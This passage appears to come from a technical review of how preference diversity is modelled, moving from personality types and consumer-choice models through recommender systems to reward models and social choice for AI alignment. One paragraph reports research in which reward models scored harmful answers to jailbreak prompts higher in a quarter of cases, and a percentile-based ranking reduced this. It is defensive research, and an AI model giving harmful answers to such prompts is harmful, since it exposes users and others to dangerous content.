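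For six psychological variables, including problem gambling, alcohol use disorder and autism, categorical results outnumbered continuous ones, and different research groups had replicated the categorical results. Religious fundamentalism also had categorical results, but from only one article. Haslam and colleagues note that all the candidates except autism involve specific behaviors, attractions or beliefs, though they call the evidence for them slender.

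The evidence that autism is a distinct category depends heavily on how researchers recruited people. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies of autism, ADHD, dyslexia and language disorders. All five studies of ADHD as a disorder favored a continuous dimension, as did both studies of language impairment. All four studies of autism as a disorder favored a category, at least in most analyses. But those four combined people from different sources or selected them by diagnosis, for example by adding patients to a sample of the general public.

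To see what this does, Toffalini and colleagues simulated a normally distributed trait and gave the top 1% of people a diagnosis. They drew 1,000 people from the general population and added 1,000 diagnosed people. The trait had no discrete groups, but the median index over 1,000 runs was 0.88, and the lowest was 0.80. A clustering program also selected two groups over one. When they drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the program selected one group and the median index fell to 0.47, in the ambiguous range.

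Only one of the autism analyses largely avoided the problem, by examining only siblings without a diagnosis. Its results still favored a category, so the question remains open for autism.

### What the tests leave out

Taxometric tests are designed to detect discrete groups, not blends of extreme types. If people's shares of two types were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the population would be continuous, and a test that correctly found no groups would not be evidence for archetypes over factors. If most people were close to 100% of one type and a few were blends, the test might indicate two groups and miss the blends.

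*Probing the overarching continuum theory*, a study of children with autism or ADHD, cites a similar complaint from a 2016 review by Borsboom and co-authors that common methods treat evidence for categories as evidence against dimensions, which leaves no room for hybrids. *Why not both?*, a paper on bilingualism, suggests two models that combine categories and dimensions, the grade of membership model and the factor mixture model. In a factor mixture model, people belong to classes but also vary continuously within them.

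### The dispute over four personality types

Personality researchers usually describe people by five continuous traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. In 2018, Gerlach and co-authors also reported at least four personality types. They used answers from more than 1.5 million people who had filled in online questionnaires to get feedback on their personality, according to Northwestern University's *Personality types are real after all* (2018).

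The researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a population as a sum of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Ones and Wiernik (2019), in *On “New” Personality Types*, explain that the usual criteria suggested 13 clusters. Because clustering programs often find clusters that aren't real, the researchers compared each one with randomized data in which the five traits were unrelated. They kept only the four clusters that were denser than the randomized data would produce. Two of these appeared in all four datasets, and the other two appeared in three.

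| Type | Center of the cluster, in standard deviations from the mean |
|---|---|
| Average | Within 0.6 on all five traits |
| Role model | Neuroticism −0.70, conscientiousness +0.78, agreeableness +0.62, extraversion +0.52 |
| Reserved | Openness −0.77, neuroticism −0.54 |
| Self-centered | Openness −0.75, extraversion +0.70, agreeableness −0.56, conscientiousness −0.44 |

All four centers are within one standard deviation of the mean on every trait, so the clusters overlap heavily. Ones and Wiernik argue that the clusters reflect correlations between traits, which make some combinations more common than others. Suppose two normally distributed traits have a correlation of 0.5 and the population has no clusters. People near the average on both traits are then 15% more common than they would be if the traits were unrelated, and people one standard deviation above average on both are 61% more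 common.

Skewed scores can make the program find several clusters even when the population has only one peak. Correlation alone wouldn't, because one tilted bell shape would fit the population. In a commentary on the original paper, Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) generated data from a single skewed distribution with one peak. The best-fitting mixture had seven bell shapes, three of which passed the density test as "meaningful clusters". The real personality scores were skewed too, though Katahira and colleagues did not measure how much this affected the four types.

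Their explanation also fits a reanalysis by Freudenstein and co-authors (2019), who found that only 42% of the people in one of the datasets belonged to any of the four types. This is close to the 45.5% of points that belonged to the three false clusters in the skewed simulation. A summary that listed only the four types would leave out most people. Ulm University's *New “Matters Arising” in Nature Human Behaviour* reports that Freudenstein and co-authors urged practitioners to keep using continuous trait scores.

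The original researchers responded in *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019). They shared the concern that it was too early to use the types in personality assessment but maintained that their computational findings were valid. They also pointed out that their critics had agreed that the analysis revealed four meaningful types.

The two sides disagree less than the word "types" suggests, because a continuous population can have denser regions without gaps. In Live Science's *Are These Four Personality Types for Real?*, Gerlach compared the clusters to lumps in pancake batter and said that people are "located all over".

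Some profiles recur across studies. In *Personality types revisited*, Kerber, Roth and Herzberg (2021) found a "resilient" type, low in neuroticism and above average on the other four traits, in all 19 studies they reviewed. It resembles Gerlach and co-authors' "role model" profile. But the studies disagreed on whether there were three, four or five types, and two of Gerlach and co-authors' four profiles were new.

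Finding a type again in new data helps rule out chance, but it doesn't prove that the type is a separate group with a gap around it. If we run k-means with two clusters on large samples from a normally distributed population, the centers will be about 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the mean every time, even though the population has no clusters.

### Classes against continuous tastes in consumer choice

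Market researchers can also compare models by how well they predict data that wasn't used to fit them. Andrews and co-authors published two such comparisons in 2002. One used ratings of product profiles and found that class models and continuous models predicted ratings of new profiles equally well. The other, *An Empirical Comparison of Logit Choice Models with Discrete versus Continuous Representations*, used simulated household purchases. The two kinds of model again predicted new choices about equally well, except when each household had made few purchases, in which case the continuous models did very poorly.

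In both studies, the continuous models fitted the original data better but did not predict better. However, Fiebig and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s suggesting that latent class models understate how much consumers differ. A class model can therefore predict well on average and still miss some of the variety in people's tastes.

Greene and Hensher compared the approaches on real people, the 274 New Zealand drivers mentioned earlier. Each driver made 16 choices among a two-lane road and two kinds of four-lane road, which differed in travel time, cost and how much of the trip the driver would spend with other vehicles close behind. Three classes fitted best:

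- 32% of drivers strongly preferred four-lane roads.
- 27% cared most about tailgating and least about cost.
- 41% cared most about cost and slightly preferred two-lane roads.

The three-class model fitted the choices better than the mixed logit, but it had 23 free parameters to the mixed logit's seven. The mixed logit let only the importance of travel time vary between drivers, while the class model also let their views on cost, tailgating and road type vary. BIC, which penalizes extra parameters, favors the class model if the sample size is taken as the 274 drivers, but the mixed logit if it is taken as their 4,384 choices.

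The models also had very different practical implications. The mixed logit implied that drivers on a two-lane road would pay an average of NZ$7.36 to save an hour. The class model's estimates for its three classes were $3.39, $7.33 and $1.26, or about $3.60 on average when weighted by class size. If travel time on two-lane roads rose by half, the mixed logit predicted that these roads' share of trips would fall by 9.3 percentage points, while the class model predicted a fall of 3.0. Greene and Hensher concluded that neither approach was clearly better overall.

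### Consumers who choose by one attribute

A person has lexicographic preferences if one attribute decides every choice and the others only break ties. Fiebig and colleagues found people who came close to this in a survey where 328 people chose between two pizza delivery services 32 times. Twenty-four people (7.3%) always chose the service with fresher ingredients, and 27 (8.2%) always chose the cheaper one. Each attribute differed between the services in 16 of the 32 choices, so someone choosing at random would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of following a given attribute every time.

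These people help explain why Fiebig and colleagues' generalized logit often beat the mixed logit. The generalized model adds the consistency multiplier described earlier to the mixed logit's personal deviations. By BIC, it did best in seven of the ten surveys, which covered medical tests, mobile phones, pizza, holidays and charge cards. A simpler model that relied mainly on the multiplier did best in the other three.

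The multiplier matters because a normal distribution has few people far from its center. Suppose fresh ingredients add one point to a service's score for the average person. Someone for whom they add five points, a weight of five, will choose the fresher of two otherwise identical pizzas 99.3% of the time. About 1.7% of people have a weight above five under a lognormal multiplier like the one in the generalized model, with a typical spread, compared with about 0.1% under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

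The two models also disagreed about how customers would react to a new product. Fiebig and colleagues imagined two identical pizza services, then had one switch to fresh ingredients and raise its price by $4. The generalized logit predicted that 8% of people would be almost certain to choose the changed service, 5% would be almost certain to reject it, and 14% would be indifferent. The mixed logit predicted that almost nobody would be at either extreme and 8% would be indifferent. A pizza company that relied on the mixed logit would miss a small group of very loyal customers.

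People who always choose by freshness or always by price are natural candidates for archetypes because they are close to pure cases. But Fiebig and colleagues did not fit a model of blends, so their results don't show that everyone else is a mixture of these types.

Surveys may exaggerate how many people choose by a single attribute. Respondents see every attribute listed, make many choices in a row and don't have to pay for the expensive option, so following one attribute is an easy shortcut. Someone who always picks fresh ingredients in a survey might care more about price in a shop. Checking this requires data from real markets as well as surveys. *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity?* (Keane and Wasi, 2016) uses both kinds of data to compare three leading models, including the mixed logit and the generalized logit.

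### What carries over to AI responses

Comparing real data with simulations also works well for annotator data. An analyst who finds clusters among annotators can simulate a population with the same skew and correlations but no clusters, then run the same clustering program on it. If similar clusters appear, the original ones are weak evidence for separate groups.

Developers should also check how they recruited their annotators, because combining crowdworkers with separately recruited experts could create two apparent camps even if preferences vary continuously in the general population. The survey of 15,000 people described earlier combined respondents from five countries and still showed a single peak, which makes it stronger evidence against distinct camps on the broad values it measured.

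Taxometric tests are harder to apply to AI feedback because they require many people to answer the same questions, which is rare in such data. Researchers could instead apply the tests to the survey answers that some datasets include alongside the comparisons.

The finding that personality is mostly continuous applies only partly to preferences about AI responses. A personality score combines answers to many questions about general tendencies, while a judgment of an AI response can depend on one conviction, such as whether a grieving person should receive religious comfort. The exceptions that Haslam and colleagues found also tend to involve specific behaviors and beliefs. A continuous model is therefore a reasonable starting point for broad style preferences, such as length and formality, but developers have less reason to assume one for moral or religious questions.

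How much people differ may also depend on the topic. In Fiebig and colleagues' surveys, allowing for differences between people improved the model's fit about twice as much for medical decisions as for product choices. So annotators who largely agree about everyday requests may disagree more about medical advice.

Continuous models did poorly when there were few purchases per household. AI developers may face the same problem, since many annotators make only a handful of comparisons. Using a few classes might help, but on PRISM a single model for everyone often did as well as personalized ones.

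Some annotators probably choose by one attribute too, such as length, but they are hard to identify from ordinary feedback. The pizza survey varied freshness and price separately, while a longer AI response usually also contains more detail, so we can't tell whether an annotator is choosing by length or by detail. Having few answers from each annotator makes this harder, because after four comparisons, one in 16 people who choose at random will have picked the longer response every time. To find annotators who choose by length, developers would need to vary length separately from other features and collect many more answers from each person.

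## Taste models in recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which films, products or posts to show each user. They often have records of hundreds of choices made by one person, far more than most reward models have, so they show what models of individual taste can do when data are plentiful.

### The standard rating model

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, predict user u's rating of item i as

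μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ · pᵤ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, bᵢ is how far item i's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and bᵤ is how generously user u rates. The item vector qᵢ and the user vector pᵤ are lists of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, which the program learns from the ratings. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. LoRe adapts this kind of factorization to text, and a similar model scores the notes that users write on social media posts.

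In Koren and colleagues' example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than the average film, and Joe rates films 0.3 lower than most people do. The baseline prediction, which leaves out Joe's particular tastes, is therefore 3.9 stars. If the model also has two dimensions, romance and action, with *Titanic* at (0.8, 0.2) and Joe at (−1, 0.5), the dot product of their coordinates is −0.8 + 0.1 = −0.7, which lowers the prediction to 3.2 stars.

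The typical person's rating is μ + bᵢ, and the other two terms add up to Joe's deviation from it. The offset bᵤ raises or lowers all of Joe's predicted ratings by the same amount, so only the product can change which films the system recommends to him.

The program fits the model by minimizing the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared offsets and vector entries. For someone who has rated nothing, only the penalty depends on bᵤ and pᵤ, so minimizing it sets both to zero, and every new user gets the typical person's ranking. As ratings arrive, the offset moves toward the user's own average deviation. If the penalty counts once per user and everything else stays fixed, the offset covers n / (n + λ) of the distance after n ratings. With λ = 5, that is half after five ratings and 90% after 45. This is the shrinkage rule from earlier, with λ equal to the noise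 variance divided by the variance between people.

If all the films a person has rated are neutral on some dimension, the penalty keeps that person's position on it at zero, however many films they have rated. Koren and colleagues suggest adding browsing history and recorded facts such as age, which gives new users a starting point closer to the positions of similar people.

### One vector for two tastes

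A single vector can also hide differences among one person's tastes. Suppose films vary on two dimensions, with horror films at (1, 0), nature documentaries at (0, 1) and true-crime documentaries at (0.7, 0.7). Someone watches horror films and nature documentaries equally often and has no interest in true crime. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which gives horror films and nature documentaries a score of 0.5 each and true crime a score of 0.7.

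A different vector would not solve this. With a vector (a, b), horror scores a, nature documentaries score b, and true crime scores 0.7(a + b), which is 1.4 times the average of the other two. If horror and nature documentaries both have positive scores, at least one of them must rank below true crime.

Opposite tastes can cancel out completely. If a dimension runs from −1 for pure escapism to 1 for very serious drama, someone who loves both extremes averages 0, so the model treats them like a new user on that dimension.

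When one taste is stronger, the weaker one can disappear from the recommendations. For someone whose viewing is 80% horror and 20% nature documentaries, the average is (0.8, 0.2), so horror scores 0.8 and nature documentaries 0.2. If there are enough horror films to fill the list, the person sees no nature documentaries. In simulations reported in *Do recommender systems benefit users?* (2015), users' weaker taste likewise got less than its share of recommendations.

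In *PinnerSage*, Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues (2020) averaged the vectors of three pins, which are images that users save on Pinterest. The pins were about painting, shoes and science fiction, and their average was closest to pins about energy-boosting breakfasts.

### Several vectors per person

Kula (2017), in *Mixture-of-tastes Models for Representing Users with Diverse Interests*, gives each user several taste vectors u₁, u₂ and so on. An item with vector q gets the score

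a₁(u₁ · q) + a₂(u₂ · q) + … + item offset

The weights a₁, a₂ and so on sum to one and depend on the item, so the horror taste can count most for horror films. The model learns a second set of vectors that determine these weights. If the two tastes are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the vectors that determine the weights are (3, 0) and (0, 3), then, ignoring item offsets, horror films and nature documentaries both score 0.95 and true crime scores 0.70.

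Kula tested the idea by hiding an item that each user had chosen and averaging 1 divided by the rank the model gave it. In models that read a user's choices in order, giving each user several tastes improved this score by 10% on film ratings, 17% on books and 26% on Amazon products. In factorization models, the gain reached 69% on Amazon, but there was none on films. Kula suggests that one dominant taste explains most choices when a few popular items get most of the attention. The factorization version with the large gain had many more parameters per user, and a version with fewer parameters did worse on Amazon than a model with one vector per user, so the benefit depends on how the model is built.

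PinnerSage finds interests by clustering each user's recent activity:

1. Collect the pins that the user saved or clicked in the last 90 days, and start with each pin in its own cluster.
2. Repeatedly merge the two clusters whose merger adds least to the sum of squared distances, and stop when the next merger would add too much.
3. Represent each cluster by its medoid, the member with the smallest total squared distance to the others.
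4. Score each cluster's importance by how many actions it contains and how recent they are.
5. Pick up to three clusters at random, favoring important ones, and recommend pins close to their medoids.

A light user may have three to five clusters and a heavy user 75 to 100. Because a medoid is a real pin, it can't represent an unrelated topic, such as breakfast for a user who likes shoes. Random selection also allows minor interests to be included sometimes. An interest with 5% of the total importance has roughly a 15% chance of being among the three selected.

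In live tests against a single time-weighted average vector, PinnerSage increased saves and clicks by 4% on the home feed and 20% for shopping. In offline tests, Pal and colleagues measured how many of a user's later choices were similar to a recommended pin. Compared with using only the user's last pin, the average vector raised this number by 28%, PinnerSage with one cluster by 33%, and PinnerSage with three clusters by 110%. Most of the offline improvement came from using several vectors instead of one.

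More recent systems learn the vectors and clusters together, which can cause interest collapse. If training updates only the vector closest to each chosen item, the same vector can be closest nearly every time, leaving the rest poorly trained. *SetMIR* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by matching each vector to a different item. The model, built for Snap's shopping ads, also estimates which of its ten vectors a user needs, and uses 6.7 on average. Without one-to-one matching, it used only 2.2 and found about 31% fewer of the relevant products in its top 100. Adding SetMIR to Snap's existing system led to a 3.1% increase in the rate at which ads resulted in purchases or similar actions, but that test didn't compare it with a single-vector version.

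Representing each user with too few vectors can make recommendations worse. Fan, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* that a model with seven clusters per user increased home-feed saves at Pinterest by 0.86%, while one with two clusters reduced them by 0.53%. Combining the seven clusters with topics users had chosen to follow raised saves by 1.09%.

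Prototype-based factorization instead builds user vectors from shared reference vectors. If it blends them into one vector, someone who is half horror and half documentary prototype ends up at (0.5, 0.5) again. SINE, a method Fan and colleagues describe, avoids this by selecting a few prototypes for each user and using them to find separate interests in the user's history. They also tried sorting users' activity into 32 shared topics. This raised saves by 0.47%, about half as much as clusters built from each user's own activity, though the two models also differed in other ways.

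### Mixtures across people and within one person

Suppose half of a population watches only horror films and the other half only nature documentaries. In another population, everyone watches both equally. Total viewing is the same, but tastes are mixed across people in the first population and within each person in the second. Linking each person's choices distinguishes the two cases, as it did for latent classes and partial membership.

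A model can include either kind of mixture without the other:

| | One taste per person | Several tastes per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same profile | Single pooled model | Model with the same mix of tastes for everyone |
| Profiles differ between people | Standard factorization, latent classes | Mixture-of-tastes models, PinnerSage, grade of membership |

LoRe, as Bose and colleagues tested it, belongs with standard factorization, because a blend of weighted sums is itself a single weighted sum.

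If a population consists of two groups with different tastes, a recommender needs a separate list for each group, but if each person has both tastes, it needs one varied list. A latent class model would put someone who watches 80% horror and some documentaries in the horror class and miss the documentaries. PinnerSage would find both interests, but it clusters each user separately, so its output doesn't show how many people share an interest or whether they are a minority.

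Kula points out that, in the data, two people who share an account look like one person with several tastes.

### Users with unusual tastes

In *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, Kowald (2025) divided 3,000 users in each of three datasets into thirds by how popular their chosen items were. The table compares the niche and mainstream thirds when a factorization model made the recommendations. Popularity lift is how much more popular the recommended items were than those the users had already chosen.

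| Data (rating scale) | Average error, niche | Average error, mainstream | Popularity lift, niche | Popularity lift, mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (1–5) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 57% | 22% |
| Anime (1–10) | 1.01 | 0.95 | 87% | 13% |
| Music (1–1,000) | 42.5 | 41.1 | 10% | 33% |

The niche third had the largest errors in every dataset, but they were only 3 to 7% larger than the mainstream third's. The gap in popularity lift was much wider for films and anime. Part of that gap is arithmetic, since even showing everyone the same list would produce a higher lift for people who start with less popular items. Music was an exception, which Kowald attributes to a measure that ignores repeat listening. Kowald tested only two older algorithms, so current systems may do better.

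Liking unpopular items is also different from being unlike other people. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that popularity bias was strongest for readers of little-known books, but that these readers often chose books on mainstream themes. Researchers call people who resemble few other users "grey sheep". *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that systems struggle with them because recommendations depend on finding similar users. A factorization model with few dimensions also struggles with them, because a dimension that matters to only a handful of people barely reduces total error. Kowald's niche third doesn't single out grey sheep, since the users in that third may have plenty in common with one another.

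Newer systems don't always recommend items that are too popular. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, tested a transformer on four public datasets. On three of them, its recommendations were on average slightly less popular than what users had chosen before, and too similar in popularity. Steering everyone toward less popular items more than doubled the mismatch with users' histories on two datasets, but reduced it by 10% on another. Making each user's recommendations more or less popular, depending on that user's estimated bias, reduced the mismatch on all four datasets by 4 to 16%. These are averages over all users, so niche users may still get recommendations that are too popular.

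*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 8.5 million Netflix subscribers that compared a frozen version of the recommender with one that received 60 days of updates. The updates shifted recommendations from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, with almost no change for the least popular half. The number of days on which people watched something rose by 0.21%. Netflix had earlier estimated that going back to matrix factorization would reduce this number by 4%.

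Aridor and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the system recommends a hit when it has too little data to identify a better match. This is like shrinkage toward the typical person, and better algorithms need less data to overcome it. But the least popular titles still benefit little, because they have too little data or too few people who would like them best. The experiment grouped titles rather than viewers, so it doesn't show how much niche viewers gained. A larger model may not be enough either, since *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026) found that popularity bias did not fall when a recommender built on a language model grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

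Another option is to give niche users their own recommender, which treats the problem as a mixture across people. Earlier simulations by Buhayh and co-authors found that letting people switch to a recommender for a niche genre improved results for users with niche tastes, with minimal loss to everyone else. In *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) simulated switching with data on films, books and video games. In the film data, only 329 of 47,899 users had the niche genre as their favorite. The effect on users varied with what happened to their data when they switched. However, these newer simulations scored recommendations by how well their genres matched a user's tastes, which favors a recommender that offers only the user's favorite genre.

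Separating niche users completely could also deprive everyone else of useful data. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found that data from very active users with niche tastes were especially valuable for improving recommendations, including those for mainstream users.

### Keeping minor interests in proportion

Calibration keeps a person's recommendations in proportion to their different tastes. If someone has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, about 70% of their recommendations should be romance and 30% action. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey, credits this idea to a 2018 paper by Steck.

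The usual measure of mismatch, which *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the genre shares p in the user's history and the shares q in the list:

sum over genres of p × ln(p / q)

If a genre is missing from the list, its q is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the method first mixes 1% of p into q. For the person whose history is 80% horror and 20% nature documentaries, a list of ten horror films has a mismatch of 0.74. Replacing one with a nature documentary reduces it to 0.04, and replacing two reduces it to zero.

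The system then chooses the list that maximizes

(1 − W) × total predicted score − W × mismatch

where W sets the importance of calibration. In the example, each horror film scores 0.8 and each nature documentary 0.2. With W = 0.5, the best list has one documentary. Getting the second one requires a W above about 0.93, because the first has already removed most of the mismatch. A system can therefore use calibration and still give a minor interest half its share.

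Calibration also leaves the scores unchanged. With a single taste vector of (0.8, 0.2), the documentaries most like horror films score highest, so the list may have the right number of documentaries without including the ones the user would like most. A separate taste vector for documentaries would help the system choose those.

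## How each representation changes a collective choice

Describing people's preferences doesn't settle what an assistant should do when those preferences conflict. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several options, including weighting groups by size, weighting them equally, helping the worst-off and letting each user choose, and notes that each reflects different normative priorities. A developer can combine any of these options with most descriptions of a population, but the choice of description still affects the outcome.

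### One population, several winners

Suppose an assistant must use one answer length for all ten people in the example, and the options are 0.2, 0.44 and 0.9. Each person's loss is the squared distance between that length and their ideal length. For the Borda count, each person gives two points to their favorite option, one to the next and none to the last.

| Length | Average loss | Worst person's loss | First choices | Borda points |
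|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.156 | 0.49 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.44 | 0.098 | 0.21 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.310 | 0.49 | 3 | 6 |

Minimizing the average loss gives 0.44, which is nobody's ideal. Majority vote and the Borda count both give 0.2. Minimizing the largest individual loss also gives 0.44. If any length is allowed, it gives 0.55, which is halfway between the most extreme ideals.

If loss were the plain distance instead of its square, the average losses would be 0.24, 0.29 and 0.46, and 0.2 would win. Squaring makes large distances count for more, which gives the three people at 0.9 more influence.

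### How the description affects the decision

A developer who lists types of people without recording how common they are can change the result by accident. For two archetypes that prefer lengths of 0.2 and 0.9, weighting them equally gives a length of 0.55. This raises the long type's weight from 34%, its average share in the population, to 50%.

The table shows the best length under squared loss for several descriptions of the same ten people.

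| Description | Reference profiles | Weighted by share | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| One center | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Two clusters | 0.243 and 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Two archetypes | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Two prototypes outside the population | 0 and 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Every description leads to the same collective choice if the shares are correct. Otherwise, the choice depends on where the reference profiles happen to be. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes keeping the shares by finding a small set of reward functions whose weights match the annotators' votes. If 30% of annotators prefer one response to another, functions with about 30% of the total weight should score the first one higher. The number of functions needed depends on how close the match must be, not on how many annotators there are.

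Shrinkage can make people appear to agree when they don't. Under the shrinkage rule described earlier, the typical estimate after two answers per person is 0.36 for people at 0.2, 0.59 for people at 0.9, and 0.46 for the person at 0.5. All three estimates are closer to 0.44 than to 0.2 or 0.9. If a developer used them to fill in people's ballots, 0.44 would win unanimously, although only one of the ten people prefers it to the other options. Shrinkage doesn't change the result of averaging, because the average of the estimates is still 0.44, but it can change the results of votes and of rules that depend on the most extreme people.

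### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Training a reward model on pooled comparisons is roughly an election by Borda count, where a response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores, given unlimited comparisons and the freedom to assign any score to any response.

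Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the model's scores rank responses in the same order as their actual win rates. If the model's predicted win rate for a response, averaged over its opponents, is lower than the actual rate, raising the response's score improves the fit, so training ends with the two rates equal for every response. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, and therefore a higher actual one.

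This result means that the length a pooled reward model ranks first can depend on how consistently people choose, even if their ideals stay the same. If each of the ten people always picks the length closer to their ideal, the win rates of 0.2, 0.44 and 0.9 are 65%, 55% and 30%, and 0.2 comes first, as in the Borda count above. With the noise assumed throughout the example, the rates are 55%, 64% and 31%, and 0.44 comes first. The order changes because noisy choices reflect how strongly people feel. The six people at 0.2 only slightly prefer 0.2 to 0.44, so they pick 0.44 about 36% of the time, while the three at 0.9 pick 0.44 over 0.2 about 94% of the time.

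Noise doesn't always make the Borda ranking match average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly and hurts low-income students a lot. Average utility would favor mentioning the grant, but the Borda score gives little extra weight to very strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can also be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

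Borda scores also favor responses that most people find acceptable. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type gives long summaries 4 points, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second gives short summaries 4 points, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The third gives medium summaries 1 point and the others 0. Short and long summaries both average 1.33 points and medium ones average only 1, but medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with the others, so the pooled model ranks them first.

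### The choice of candidates

The Borda winner can also depend on which other responses are available. Suppose the assistant's candidates also include lengths of 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7. Without noise, 0.44 now gets 32 Borda points and 0.2 gets 31, so the winner changes. Nobody's preferences have changed, and none of the new lengths is anyone's favorite. The person at 0.5 ranks 0.44 above all three new lengths and 0.2 below them, which gives 0.44 enough extra points to win.

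Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicate responses can distort rewards, particularly for language models, which often generate many versions of the same answer. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) suggests grouping similar responses before comparing them, but doesn't establish how often this distortion occurs in practice.

The collective choice also depends on how often researchers show each response, and more data would not remove this dependence. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising one response's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two the pooled model prefers. They also estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, treating the answer options as the candidates. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could alter the winner.

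### Detecting hidden disagreement

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of scores instead of one. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the model predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A response that half of people love and the other half hate will win about half of its comparisons, whether the alternative is fairly good or fairly bad. No single score fits that pattern, but a wide distribution of scores does. Another version of the method assigns probabilities to a fixed list of score levels.

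To measure hidden disagreement across a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses)

A low r² suggests that something missing from the model's input has a large effect on people's choices. One test used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The version with normal distributions had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 on the two combined. The version with score levels also had its lowest r² on the combined data.

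The method can then penalize contested responses by ranking all responses by the first percentile of their scores instead of the mean. For 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher. Ranking by the first percentile reduced this to 13% with score levels and 20% with normal distributions, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by about two percentage points.

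Applying the cautious ranking to disagreements between people would give those who strongly dislike a response something like a veto over it. A veto makes sense for instructions on building weapons, but less sense for a religious response that some users want and others dislike.

As is usual with anonymous data, a low r² can come from careless annotators as well as from lasting disagreement. The model also treats the scores of different responses as independent, so it can show that two responses are contested but not whether the same people like both.

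### The case for average reward

Shirali and colleagues argue that when one assistant has to serve everyone, developers should maximize the average reward across people. Adding the same number to all of one person's rewards leaves that person's choice probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't detect the shift, and an aggregation rule should rank responses the same way before and after it. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards does this.

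The max-min rule, which maximizes the lowest reward that anyone receives, fails this test. In the ten-person example, a person's score for an answer is −10 times the squared distance between its length and their ideal, and max-min picks 0.44 from the three options. Adding 5 to every score of the four people whose ideal isn't 0.2 leaves everyone's individual choices unchanged. But the lowest scores become 0 for length 0.2, −0.58 for 0.44 and −4.9 for 0.9, so max-min now picks 0.2.

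A developer can defend max-min by fixing the scale in another way, for example by assuming, as in the table of losses, that everyone is equally satisfied at their own ideal. This assumption about people's welfare may be reasonable, but comparisons cannot test it.

Averaging Bradley–Terry scores gives more influence to people who choose more consistently, because their scores are more spread out. This is fair if consistency reflects strong feelings, but not if it reflects careful reading. Shirali and colleagues also accept that the choice of aggregation rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

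### What averaging needs to know about annotators

As described earlier, anonymous comparisons can't reveal which response has the higher average reward. Linking pairs of answers by the same annotator allows an approximate correction. If d is the average gap between two responses' scores, V is the variance of that gap between people and S is the logistic function, the share of people who prefer the first response is approximately

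S(d) + ½ S″(d) × V

S″ measures how the logistic curve bends. In the earlier example, where 60% of people favor A by two points and 40% favor B by four, d is −0.4 and V is 8.64. If we ignore V, we expect A to win 40% of comparisons. The correction raises this to 61%, which overshoots the true figure of 54% but correctly puts A above 50%.

An exact method is possible if someone of every type judges every pair. Suppose there are two types, and their scores favor A over B by d₁ and d₂. Then

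P(both pick A) / P(both pick B) = e^(d₁) × e^(d₂) = e^(d₁ + d₂)

We can therefore calculate the total gap, and so the average, from the unanimous answers. But this discards the disagreements, which can be most of the data. If one type favors A by two points and the other favors B by four, they agree only 13% of the time. Shirali and colleagues study a broad class of methods that train the assistant directly on such comparisons. They prove that with more than three types, no method in this class can use the disagreements and still guarantee finding the best policy.

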